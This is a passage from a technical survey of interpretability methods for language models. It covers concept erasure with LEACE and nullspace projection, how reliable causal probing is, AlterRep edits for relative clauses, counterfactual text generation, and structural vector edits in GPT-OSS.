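| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56%, 27% | 73%, 74% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62%, 1% | 24%, 50% |

The predicted mistakes were common, except that Llama almost never made the third kind. This supports the marker explanation more strongly than the projection alone does, because the new examples test it on unaltered models. The repair rates are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever single layer worked best, and Llama's 50% in the last row is based on about three examples. Erasing the marker helped CodeLlama least in the peach case, probably because that case also requires the model to track the order of events.

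## Does removal from representations remove only the target?

Elazar and colleagues used BERT's predictions to check their removals for side effects. In later studies, researchers also examined the altered vectors and tested the removal methods on models whose behaviour they already understood.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, score interventions on two scales from 0 to 1. Completeness measures how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changes other properties. Both scores come from validation probes, which predict properties from the vectors but are not used to alter them. A validation probe gives a probability for each value of a property, such as 0.9 for "singular" and 0.1 for "plural".

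The scores depend on the distance between two sets of probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

$$\delta(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z |p(z) - q(z)|.$$

For a property with two values, this is the difference between the two probabilities of "singular".

An intervention can switch a property to another value or erase it. After a perfect switch to the value $z'$, the probe should be certain of $z'$. After a perfect erasure, it should give all $k$ values the same probability. If $\hat p$ stands for the probe's probabilities after the intervention and $u$ for equal probabilities, completeness is

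$$C_{\text{switch}} = \hat p(z'), \qquad C_{\text{erase}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat p, u).$$

Selectivity compares the probabilities for some other property before and after the intervention, $p_o$ and $\hat p_o$:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat p_o, p_o)}{\delta_{\max}},$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible distance from $p_o$.

In a made-up example, a researcher erases the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, and the probe then gives "singular" a probability of 0.6 and "plural" 0.4. These are 0.1 away from equal probabilities, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If the erasure also lowers the probability that another noun is singular from 0.9 to 0.6, that is a change of 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.67.

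Canby and colleagues combine completeness ($C$) and selectivity ($S$) into a measure of reliability, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is low if either score is low. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low reliability.

### Erasing a property or switching it

Canby and colleagues tested six intervention methods on BERT, using sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT had to prefer "locks" to "lock". The interventions targeted the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and were supposed to leave the number of the noun just before the gap, "keys", unchanged. The sentences came from Wikipedia, and the team trained the validation probes on different sentences from the probes that guided the interventions.

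Two of the methods, iterative nullspace projection and RLACE, erase the property. RLACE searches for a projection that keeps a competing classifier from recovering it. The other four methods change the property to a different value. AlterRep takes the classifiers from iterative nullspace projection and moves each vector across their boundaries. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack adjust the vector until a small neural network predicts the new value from it. The table gives the scores for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

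| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Switch | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Switch | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | Erase | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erase | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

For every method, making the intervention stronger generally raised its completeness and lowered its selectivity. The three neural-network methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The erasing methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

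AlterRep had a completeness of 1.00 and iterative nullspace projection had 0.33, although both used the same classifiers. A score of 0.33 means that after erasure, the validation probe still assigned one of the two values a probability of about 0.83 on average.

Part of this gap may come from the measurement. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject whose number is missing, so the validation probes were never trained on erased vectors. For such vectors, a probe might default to the more common label. About 70% of the subjects were singular. If a probe gave "singular" a probability of 0.7 for every erased vector, completeness would be only 0.6, even though the probe could no longer distinguish singular subjects from plural ones. The selectivity scores also have a weakness, because the probe for the second noun was 88% accurate and always predicting "singular" would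 have been about 82% accurate.

The result is a problem for amnesic probing under either explanation. If the validation probes are right, the "erased" property may still be available to BERT, so unchanged predictions don't show that BERT doesn't use it. If the probes are unreliable because the vectors are unfamiliar, BERT may be unreliable for the same reason, which could explain a drop in its accuracy. Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on the altered vectors, which tests whether the information is still there in a linear form, but not how a component that wasn't retrained, such as the rest of BERT, responds to those vectors.

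Canby and colleagues conclude that switching a property's value is better than erasing it. Switching works well for properties like number, where the other value makes sense. It is harder to apply to part of speech, since nobody knows what the vector for "the" should look like if "the" were a verb. A perfect switch should also make BERT choose the wrong verb nearly every time, whereas a perfect erasure should leave it guessing. AlterRep, a switching method, reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero for most intervention strengths, but some of its larger effect would appear even if both methods worked perfectly.

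### Mean projection and LEACE

Mean projection and LEACE, unlike iterative nullspace projection, use averages to calculate which directions to remove. The mathematics is simplest for a property with two values, such as singular and plural.

Let $d$ be the average singular vector minus the average plural vector, and let $m$ be the average of all the vectors. The covariance matrix $S$ records how much each number in the vectors varies and how the numbers vary together. (The formulas below assume that $S$ has an inverse.)

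Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear classifiers can learn nothing about the property if and only if the two groups have the same average vector. Their proof covers every convex loss, including the usual loss for training classifiers. With such a loss, replacing each vector with its group's average never increases a linear classifier's average loss. If the two averages are equal, the replacement makes all the vectors identical, so no linear classifier can do better than one that ignores its input.

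Accuracy is not a convex loss, so a hand-picked rule can occasionally do better than chance. Suppose the singular words have the values −1, −1 and 2 and the plural words have 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are zero, but a rule that answers "plural" for every positive number is right four times out of six, though ordinary training would not find it.

To erase the property, then, a method has to make the averages equal. One way is to subtract a multiple of $d$ from each vector:

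$$x' = x - t(x)\,d, \qquad t(x) = \frac{a^\top (x - m)}{a^\top d}.$$

The average of $a^\top x$ differs between the groups by $a^\top d$, so the average of $t(x)$ differs by 1. The subtraction therefore removes $d$, which is the whole difference between the group averages. This works for any $a$ with $a^\top d \neq 0$, and the two methods choose $a$ differently.

Mean projection uses $a = d$. It also leaves out $m$, which only shifts every vector by the same amount:

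$$x_{\text{MP}} = x - d\,\frac{d^\top x}{d^\top d}.$$

LEACE uses $a = S^{-1}d$:

$$x_{\text{LEACE}} = x - d\,\frac{d^\top S^{-1}(x - m)}{d^\top S^{-1} d}.$$

LEACE's choice makes the change as small as possible. The average squared distance that the vectors move is the squared length of $d$ times the variance of $t$:

$$\lVert d \rVert^2\,\frac{a^\top S a}{(a^\top d)^2} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert d \rVert^2}{d^\top S^{-1} d}.$$

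The inequality is a form of Cauchy–Schwarz, with equality when $a$ is a multiple of $S^{-1}d$. Applying the same argument to each coordinate separately shows that linear maps that move vectors in directions besides $d$ do no better. Belrose and colleagues also proved that LEACE remains the best choice when some directions count more than others in measuring distance.

They give an example with four vectors. The labels "singular" and "plural" are added here. The second number in each vector is 1 more than the first for a singular word and 1 less for a plural word.

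| Word | Vector | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Singular | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Plural | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Plural | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The group averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so $d = (0, 2)$ and $m = (0, 0)$. The other quantities are

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1}d = \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d^\top S^{-1} d = 4.$$

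For the vector (1, 2), mean projection subtracts $(0, 2) \times 4/4$, which leaves (1, 0). LEACE subtracts $(0, 2) \times 2/4$, which leaves (1, 1). Mean projection moves the four vectors by squared distances of 4, 0, 0 and 4, an average of 2. LEACE moves each vector by a squared distance of 1.

Both methods make the singular and plural words indistinguishable. Mean projection sets the second number to zero, which also removes what that number had in common with the first. LEACE uses the first number to calculate how much of the second is due to the property, and removes only that part. LEACE does not make the smallest change to every vector, since mean projection leaves two of these four unchanged.

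### Repeating the BERT experiments

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared the three methods by repeating amnesic probing on BERT for dependency labels, fine-grained part of speech and coarse part of speech. Iterative nullspace projection removed 779, 765 and 240 directions for these properties, while mean projection and LEACE removed only 41, 45 and 12. The first number can exceed the vectors' 768 dimensions because many directions overlapped. After each method, new linear probes were about as accurate as always guessing the most common label, or less accurate.

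The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word when it could see the word in the input. Its accuracy before any removal was 94.1%. The second figure in each pair is for removing the same number of random directions.

| Property | Iterative projection, random | Mean projection, random | LEACE, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7, 4.7 | 79.5, 94.0 | 86.8, 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6, 4.9 | 65.4, 93.9 | 71.0, 94.0 |
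| Coarse part of speech | 73.0, 90.2 | 86.9, 94.1 | 90.2, 94.0 |

With mean projection and LEACE, the random removals did almost no harm and the targeted removals always did more harm, so the experiment could show an effect for all three properties. With iterative projection, it could show one only for coarse part of speech.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues explain that later rounds of iterative projection remove increasingly random directions because the classifiers have little information left to find. Consistent with this, the average cosine similarity between original and altered vectors after iterative projection was only 0.31 for dependency labels and 0.37 for fine part of speech. For all three properties, it was at least 0.80 after mean projection and at least 0.89 after LEACE. When they restored the correct labels and retrained the final step, accuracy rose above 96% for every property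 with mean projection and LEACE, but only to 87% for dependency labels with iterative projection.

The estimated importance of a property also depended on the removal method. Removing coarse part of speech lowered BERT's performance by 21 points with iterative projection, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. After subtracting the effect of random removal, the drop for iterative projection was still 17 points, so the random control did not correct for most of the difference. The directions that iterative projection removes may contain more useful information than random ones, or traces of part of speech that linear probes can't detect.

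The broader pattern from the original experiment held. Removing coarse part of speech with LEACE lowered accuracy on determiners by 68 points and barely changed accuracy on nouns. Judging by the percentages, this breakdown probably included only about 34 determiners, and all the published results come from a single run. The evidence that BERT relies on part of speech for grammatical words is therefore fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

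Belrose and colleagues found that the removal method can also change which layer appears to matter. They erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. Iterative projection had its largest effect at layer 6, after removing 360 dimensions. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, had little effect before layer 8, and had its largest effect at layer 11.

Belrose and colleagues also removed part-of-speech information from every layer of larger models. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. SAL, which is equivalent to mean projection for properties with two values, raised the loss to 3.24. They infer that SAL damaged other information and would have exaggerated the importance of part of speech.

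LEACE may have caused such damage too. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models tested did worse than a program that ignores context and predicts words only by their frequency. A model that had lost only part of speech should still be able to use a text's topic, for example. Making the smallest possible change at each layer evidently doesn't guarantee a small side effect after the changes pass through the whole network.

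### Information that linear probes miss

LEACE does nothing if the vectors with and without a property have the same average, even when the property is easy to identify from the vectors in another way. Suppose one position is equally often −2 or 2 in the vectors for past-tense verbs, and equally often −1 or 1 in those for present-tense verbs. Both averages are zero, so LEACE leaves the vectors unchanged. A network that ignores the minus signs can still identify the tense every time, and the layers of a Transformer can compute such functions.

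The objection is weakest at the last layer, where BERT uses the vectors almost linearly. If linear removal has no effect at an earlier layer, the model may still use the property nonlinearly. A large effect is still informative, provided the removal was selective.

Some recent methods try to remove nonlinear traces as well. Saillenfest and Lemberger's *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a property became steadily harder to recover as their method kept fewer dimensions. Keeping fewer dimensions also leaves less room for other information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes this trade-off as inherent and derives limits on how much other information can survive perfect erasure.

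In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train a network to compress each vector $x$ into a code $z$. A second network learns to rebuild $x$ from $z$ and the property's value $c$. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and any statistical dependence between $z$ and $c$. If the second network can rebuild $x$ perfectly and $z$ is independent of $c$, then $z$ contains everything in $x$ except the property.

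This guarantee assumes that the rest of the information is independent of the property. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that without this independence, no method can both erase the property perfectly and preserve everything else. In their simulation, a small dependence caused only a small loss. Real training also won't meet the two conditions exactly, so the guarantee applies to an ideal case.

Their method is also awkward to use for amnesic probing. BERT's next layer can't process the code $z$, so a researcher would first have to turn it back into a vector that the layer can process. That requires choosing a value for the property, so the intervention would switch the property's value instead of erasing it.

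### Properties that occur together

In practice, the other information in a representation is rarely independent of the property being removed. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show how this can make a model appear to use a property that it ignores. They trained models to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In such data, contradictions more often contain words like "never" and "nobody", so negation is correlated with the right answer.

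A probe for negation can also pick up features of contradiction, even if the features of negation alone would give it perfect accuracy. Many classifiers learn a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If features of contradiction help move a few difficult examples farther from the boundary, the probe will give those features some weight. Removing the probe's direction then removes some information about contradiction and mixes the rest with information about negation.

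To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained each classifier on examples where the unwanted property never varied, so the classifier should not have depended on that property or been affected by its removal. But when the property was correlated with the right answer in the data used for removal, iterative nullspace projection eventually reduced the contradiction classifier to guessing. On two tasks with tweets, where the unwanted properties were the writer's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. A researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that all these classifiers used the property.

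Stopping the removal earlier did not solve the problem. In a test with artificial text, the classifier had to detect number words, and sentence length was the unwanted property. When the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier's accuracy began to fall at about the seventh step of the removal. By then, the removal had made the classifier depend on length, which it had previously ignored, and changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

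Random removals would not necessarily reveal this error, because they don't target the features the classifier uses. Restoring the labels is a better check, but it can also mislead. If the labels for negation and contradiction agree in 80% of cases, a retrained classifier could reach 80% accuracy from the restored labels alone.

LEACE does less damage, but it can't avoid the conflict. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general result that applies to this example. Let $q_1$ be the share of contradictions among sentence pairs with negation, and $q_0$ the share among pairs without it. Suppose a linear classifier can't detect negation among the contradictions or among the other pairs. Each of these two classes then has a single average vector, $a$ for contradictions and $b$ for the others, whether or not negation is present. The average difference between pairs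 with and without negation is

$$\left[q_1 a + (1 - q_1) b\right] - \left[q_0 a + (1 - q_0) b\right] = (q_1 - q_0)(a - b).$$

LEACE makes this difference zero. If negation and contradiction are correlated, $q_1$ and $q_0$ differ, so $a$ must equal $b$, which means LEACE has also removed the linear information about contradiction. If LEACE preserves any of that information, negation must remain detectable within at least one of the classes.

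He and colleagues tested this on vectors from image models, using 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. After LEACE, the erased attribute remained detectable within the classes for all four models they tried. They propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each class instead. On chest X-rays, this version prevented most of the accuracy loss that ordinary LEACE caused on the main task. The experiments used no text, but the proof applies to vectors of any kind.

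For amnesic probing, removal within classes would test whether a model uses information about negation that can't be predicted from the correct label. This question is narrower than whether the model uses negation at all, but the answer is easier to interpret. A simpler precaution is to find the directions using data in which the two properties are independent, as Canby and colleagues did when training their validation probes.

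### Spare copies of the same information

A model can also appear not to use a property that it does use. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) consider a vector that contains two copies of a sentence's structure. If the probe uses one copy and the model uses the other, an edit guided by the probe changes only the probe's copy. The model's output stays the same, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model doesn't use the structure.

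To look for such copies, Tucker and colleagues split BERT's 768-number vectors in half and estimated how much information each half contained about a word's depth in the sentence's syntax tree. The estimates were 2.2 nats (a unit of information) for the first half, 2.6 for the second, and only 2.7 for both together. Without any overlap, the total would have been about 4.8.

Their solution is a dropout probe. Training hides a changing random selection of the numbers in each vector, so the probe can't depend on one copy and has to learn to use all of them. Edits guided by the probe should then change every copy.

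Tucker and colleagues used dropout probes to edit the vectors of a version of BERT trained to answer questions. The inputs were ambiguous sentences such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", followed by "Who had the telescope?", and each edit was meant to favour one reading. The edits shifted the model's answers in the expected direction on all three sets of sentences. Earlier work with ordinary probes had found no sign that the model used sentence structure to answer such questions.

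Larger effects could also mean that the edits were less selective, and Tucker and colleagues did not measure damage to other properties. But in a further experiment, they edited the vectors for 288 difficult questions to match the correct structure, and the model's answers typically improved. Indiscriminate damage would be unlikely to improve answers, so lower selectivity is less likely to be the whole explanation.

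Edits made with dropout probes never changed the probabilities for ambiguous sentences by more than one percentage point in two versions of BERT that classify whether one sentence follows from another. This is weak evidence that the models don't use structure, because they predicted "entailment" for every one of these sentences and may have been too confident for the edits to matter.

Redundancy is a smaller problem for LEACE than for the edits that Tucker and colleagues studied. Those edits stop once the probe predicts the new structure, whereas LEACE removes the correlation between the property and every number in the vector, so it erases both copies if a vector contains two linear ones. It can still miss a nonlinear copy, a copy in another layer, or one in the vector of a neighbouring word. For example, in "federal prison", erasing the fact that "prison" is a noun from the vector for "prison"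 does not remove any information about the next word that the vector for "federal" contains. Concept scrubbing deals with copies in other layers, but it usually removes only each word's own label, so information about neighbouring words can remain.

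## Comparing edits to text with edits to vectors

Most targets suit either edits to text or edits to vectors, but not both. A researcher can't delete a word's part of speech from a sentence because it has no phrase of its own, and nobody knows which direction in a model's vectors represents the fact that Diveroli went to a federal prison. A relative clause suits both kinds of edit. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", a researcher can delete "that the officers love" because it is an optional constituent. A model may also record in its vectors that "love" is inside the clause and "is" is outside it, and a researcher could try to edit that information.

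### Pushing a verb into a relative clause

The clause boundary matters for choosing the verb, because "is" has to agree with "skater" even though "officers" is closer. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT uses the boundary to make this choice. They masked the verb and used the AlterRep method to edit its vector to resemble that of a word either inside or outside the clause.

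To find the relevant directions, they trained linear classifiers to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The training sentences included pairs such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". "Book" is inside a relative clause only in the first, so the classifiers could not succeed by memorising words. All the verbs were in the past tense, which does not show whether a subject is singular or plural, so the classifiers were unlikely to learn grammatical number instead.

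Eight rounds of iterative nullspace projection gave eight directions at right angles to each other. Amnesic probing would remove the part of the vector that lies along them. AlterRep keeps that part but controls its sign. Let $w_1, \dots, w_8$ be the directions, each of length 1, and let $h_N$ be what remains of the vector $h$ after projection. The two edited vectors are

$$h_{\text{in}} = h_N + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{8} |w_i^\top h|\, w_i, \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h_N - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{8} |w_i^\top h|\, w_i.$$

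All eight classifiers now place $h_{\text{in}}$ inside a clause and $h_{\text{out}}$ outside one. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and Ravfogel and colleagues used 4. In a made-up example with that value and a single direction $w = (1, 0)$, the vector (−0.5, 2) becomes (2, 2) for "inside" and (−2, 2) for "outside". Projection would give (0, 2). The original vector was already on the "outside" side of the boundary, but the "outside" edit still moves it farther from the boundary.

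The test sentences ended in "is" or "are" plus an adjective, with 1,750 sentences for each type of clause. Ravfogel and colleagues edited the hidden verb's vector at one layer, ran the remaining layers normally, and calculated

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{P(\text{wrong verb})}{P(\text{wrong verb}) + P(\text{right verb})}.$$

If BERT uses the boundary as English grammar requires, the "inside" edit should make its predicted verb agree with "officers" and raise the error, while the "outside" edit should lower the error. Neither edit should have an effect when both nouns have the same number or when there is no relative clause.

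BERT-base started with an average error of 8% on sentences whose two nouns differed in number. The "inside" edit raised this by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7 of 12. The "outside" edit lowered it by at most 2 points, at layer 6, and the error bars before and after overlapped. Because the initial error left little room for improvement, Ravfogel and colleagues looked separately at sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, and found that the error fell by up to 16 points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any disturbance is more likely to help than to hurt on sentences chosen because BERT got them wrong.

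The edits had the predicted effects only in the middle layers, although probes could find the boundary at every layer. Ten sets of random directions produced at most very small changes, which didn't match the predictions. The edits caused no significant change in sentences without a relative clause. One of these was "The bankers knew the officer ___ nice", which contains a different kind of embedded clause, so the directions seem specific to relative clauses.

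Ravfogel and colleagues used five types of relative clause, including "the conspiracy that the employee welcomed", "the conspiracy welcomed by the employee" and "the employee that welcomed the conspiracy". Directions learned from one type also changed BERT's verb predictions in sentences with the others, though less strongly. BERT therefore seems to represent relative clauses in a partly shared way, with some information specific to each type. BERT-large gave similar results in layers 12 to 17 of 24. In the smaller models, random directions did more damage, and in the smallest, with two layers, no layer behaved as predicted.

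### Deleting the same clause

Deleting the clause removes the competing noun and leaves "The skater ___ happy". If BERT makes fewer errors on the short sentence, something in the clause was causing the extra errors, but that result would not show whether BERT represents where the clause ends. The table compares three imaginary models that choose the verb by different rules.

| Rule for choosing the verb | Full sentence | Clause deleted | Vector edited to "inside" |
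|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the nearest noun | Wrong | Right | Still wrong |
| Agree with the first noun | Right | Right | Still right |
| Agree with the noun on the same side of the clause boundary | Right | Right | Wrong |

The deletion has its largest effect on the nearest-noun model, which does not represent clauses. The deletion cannot separate the other two models, because both give the right answer before and after it. The vector edit can separate them, and so could a well-chosen sentence such as "The bankers knew the officer ___ nice", on which the first-noun rule fails. But a researcher who relies on text has to think of each rival rule in advance and write sentences on which it fails. The modifier tests on SyntaxGym, which insert a clause instead of deleting one, have the same limitation.

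The vector edit is equally unsuited to questions that call for deletion. In the fact-checking example about North Vietnam, the clause "which existed from 1945 to 1976" gives the date that the model needs. Deleting the clause removes that date, but editing the vector to make "existed" look as if it were outside the clause would leave 1976 in the text, where the model could still use it.

Deletion tests whether the output depends on a clause's content, while AlterRep tests whether the model uses the clause's boundary when predicting a verb. Running both on the agreement sentences would be useful, because the error rate after deleting the clause would show how much of BERT's original 8% error rate an ideal "outside" edit could have repaired.

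### Turning an edited vector back into text

Nobody can read $h_{\text{in}}$ and confirm that it differs from the original only in the intended way. Feder and colleagues based CausaLM on the premise that a counterfactual representation is a good substitute for the representation of a properly edited text. One way to check such a premise is to produce the text that the edited vector would correspond to.

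Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, did this for short biographies. An encoder called GTR-base turned each biography into a single vector, and they edited the vector to change the person's gender. If $\text{enc}$ is the encoder, $f$ the edit and $\text{enc}^{-1}$ a model trained to reverse the encoder, the new text is

$$s' = \text{enc}^{-1}\big(f(\text{enc}(s))\big).$$

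The reversing model writes a first guess, encodes it, compares the result with the target vector, and revises its guess. It repeats this 20 times.

They tried three edits. LEACE erases gender from the vectors. MiMiC shifts the vectors for one gender so that their average and covariance match those for the other. MiMiC+ does the same, then shifts them further in the same direction. Five annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the gender of the person in each text. After MiMiC changed men's biographies to women's, the annotators judged 86% to be about women, compared with 10% of the originals. In the other direction, the share they judged to be about men rose from 3% to 82%.

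Erasure did not produce neutral texts. When LEACE removed gender from women's biographies, annotators judged 66% to be about men, 26% about women and only 8% unclear, probably because the reversing model has to write some pronoun even when the vector no longer indicates one.

The texts also contained unintended changes. One biography said that a Florida lawyer, Barry Wax, "was selected to Super Lawyers for 2017 - 2018". In the MiMiC version, Ms. Wax received the honour in 2016, and the text included a new list of her practice areas, including family law. Some of these changes come from the reversal. Avitan and colleagues note that their reversing model often alters numbers and places even without an edit. A classifier trained to predict professions from biographies reversed without an edit was 81.5% accurate, compared with 86.4% for one trained on the originals, so the reversal loses some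 relevant information.

To separate the effects of the edits from those of the reversal, they compared word frequencies in the edited texts with those in texts that had gone through the reversal alone. Changing men to women made "Ms", "maternal" and "domestic" more common and "enterprise", "prof" and "hardware" less common. In doctors' biographies, "Ms" often replaced "Dr." Changing women to men made "developer" more common. The gender direction used in the edits therefore also included associations with work and family.

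Amini and colleagues' Spanish program changes only the noun and the words that agree with it, so it would not have changed "Dr." A vector edit captures whatever distinguishes the two groups in the training data, which helps in discovering a model's associations but makes it harder to isolate one property.

The edits did little harm to fluency. Annotators showed no significant preference for the originals over most of the edited texts, but they did find the originals more readable when MiMiC or MiMiC+ had changed women to men. The edited texts were more predictable than the originals to another language model, Mistral 7B, with perplexities of 18.3 to 19.1 against 22.6. This difference comes from the reversal, which tends to replace unusual wording with ordinary wording. Unedited biographies that went through it had a perplexity of 18.2.

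### Regenerating a text with the same random choices

When generating text, language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so two continuations of the same prompt will differ even without any edit. Comparing texts generated before and after an intervention therefore mixes the intervention's effect with chance.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, remove the chance element by reusing the same random numbers. The model gives every possible next word $m$ a score $\phi_m$. Their procedure adds a random number $u_m$ to each score and picks the word with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, for which $P(u \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. With this choice, each word wins exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. Word $m$ wins with a total of $x$ if its own total is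 $x$ and all the others are lower. Multiplying those probabilities and adding up over all $x$ gives

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{\phi_m - x} \exp\left(-Z e^{-x}\right) dx = \frac{e^{\phi_m}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{\phi_j},$$

which is the standard formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities.

Suppose a model completing "The Louvre is in the city of" gives "Paris" a score of 3.0 and "Rome" a score of 1.0. If the random numbers added to these scores are 0.2 and 0.9, the totals are 3.2 and 1.9, and the model writes "Paris". A researcher then edits the model to place the museum in Rome, and the scores become 1.5 and 2.5. With the same random numbers, the totals are 1.7 and 3.4, so the model would have written "Rome".

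The method also works when nobody recorded the random numbers used to generate a text. The researchers draw new random numbers that would have made the original model write exactly that text, then run the edited model with them.

They tested several interventions on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. Some, such as MiMiC, altered vectors. Others, such as MEMIT, which rewrites single facts, altered the weights. For each intervention, the original model continued 500 openings of Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the procedure then found what the edited model would have written. The sentences were chosen at random, so an edit about the Louvre should hardly ever have affected them. MEMIT was the most precise method, yet its texts typically differed from the originals by 10% to 15% in edit distance. This is partly because once one word changes, the model continues from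 a different text, so later words change too.

The researchers also looked at 75 sentences that did place the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% placed it in Rome and the rest still placed it in Paris. Other details changed too. In one original, Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308, while in its counterpart Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues count such changes as either side effects or associations between places and other details. A pope is a more plausible founder for a museum in Rome, so a good counterfactual might well include that change. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" by hand would have been a smaller edit, but it would have kept Bernard le Gendre as the founder and made the text less coherent.

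What the model would have written depends partly on how we assume the random choice works. Another common method divides a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per word, each as long as the word's probability, and a single random number picks the word. Suppose "red", "green" and "blue" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random number is 0.75, which picks "green". An edit then makes "red" less likely, changing the probabilities to 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32. The same number now picks "blue", although the probabilities of "green" and "blue" rose by the same proportion. The Gumbel method would have kept "green", because it changes a word only if the edit makes the new word more likely relative to the old one. Other methods share this property, however, and we can't tell which one is right from the model's probabilities alone.

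Researchers can also keep the random numbers used in sampling fixed when they edit the input. Ravfogel and colleagues describe parallel work by Chatzi and colleagues, who did this while changing details in a prompt, such as the name of a story's main character. A researcher could do the same when deleting an optional constituent, so that long answers to the original and shortened prompts would not differ merely by chance.

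### Moving phrases between positions

The vector edits described so far change one property at a time. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) edited the structure of whole sentences inside GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI that is much larger and newer than BERT.

They start from a hypothesis about how vectors store structure. Adding up one vector per word would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same total. McCoy and colleagues propose that the model instead combines each word with its position in the sentence. If $f_i$ is the vector for a word and $r_i$ the vector for its position, the representation is

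$$v = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and $W$ and $b$ convert the result into the model's format. The researchers chose the list of positions, such as "adjective of the object", and trained the vectors, $W$ and $b$ to match GPT-OSS's representations. Replacing GPT-OSS's representations of the input with these approximations lowered its accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on six tasks.

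Moving a word is then a matter of arithmetic. To turn "The doctor helped the clever lawyer" into "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", they subtract the term for "clever" as adjective of the object and add the term for "clever" as adjective of the subject:

$$v' = v - W(f_{\text{clever}} \otimes r_{\text{object}}) + W(f_{\text{clever}} \otimes r_{\text{subject}}).$$

If each word's vector also contains information about all the words before it, one move requires editing the vectors of many words at every layer.

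GPT-OSS then rewrote the sentence in the present tense, as a test of whether the move had worked. The edit counted as a success if the model answered as though it had read the other sentence. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject succeeded 98.0% of the time, moving a prepositional phrase 89.2%, and moving a relative clause 95.8%. Some of the clause moves also required a new verb form. If "who helped the baker" moves from "the lawyer" to "the doctors", for example, the present-tense verb has to change from "helps" to "help". The average success rate was 90.3% over 31 kinds of edit, which also covered arithmetic, logic and computer code.

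These edits might only have changed a word's place in the word order, which is simpler than its place in the structure. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of moves like these:

- "The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the *popular* librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the *popular* tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the *popular* librarian".

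In both sentences, "popular" moves from fifth place to eighth. In one it moves from a prepositional phrase into the main clause, and in the other it moves from the main clause into a prepositional phrase. If only word order mattered, the edit made for one sentence would also work on the other. The table shows how often each edit succeeded in the present-tense task, both on the sentence it was made for and on the other sentence in the pair. Each cell gives the results for the two sentences.

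| Where the adjective moves | Own edit | Partner's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Between prepositional phrase and main clause, to a later place | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
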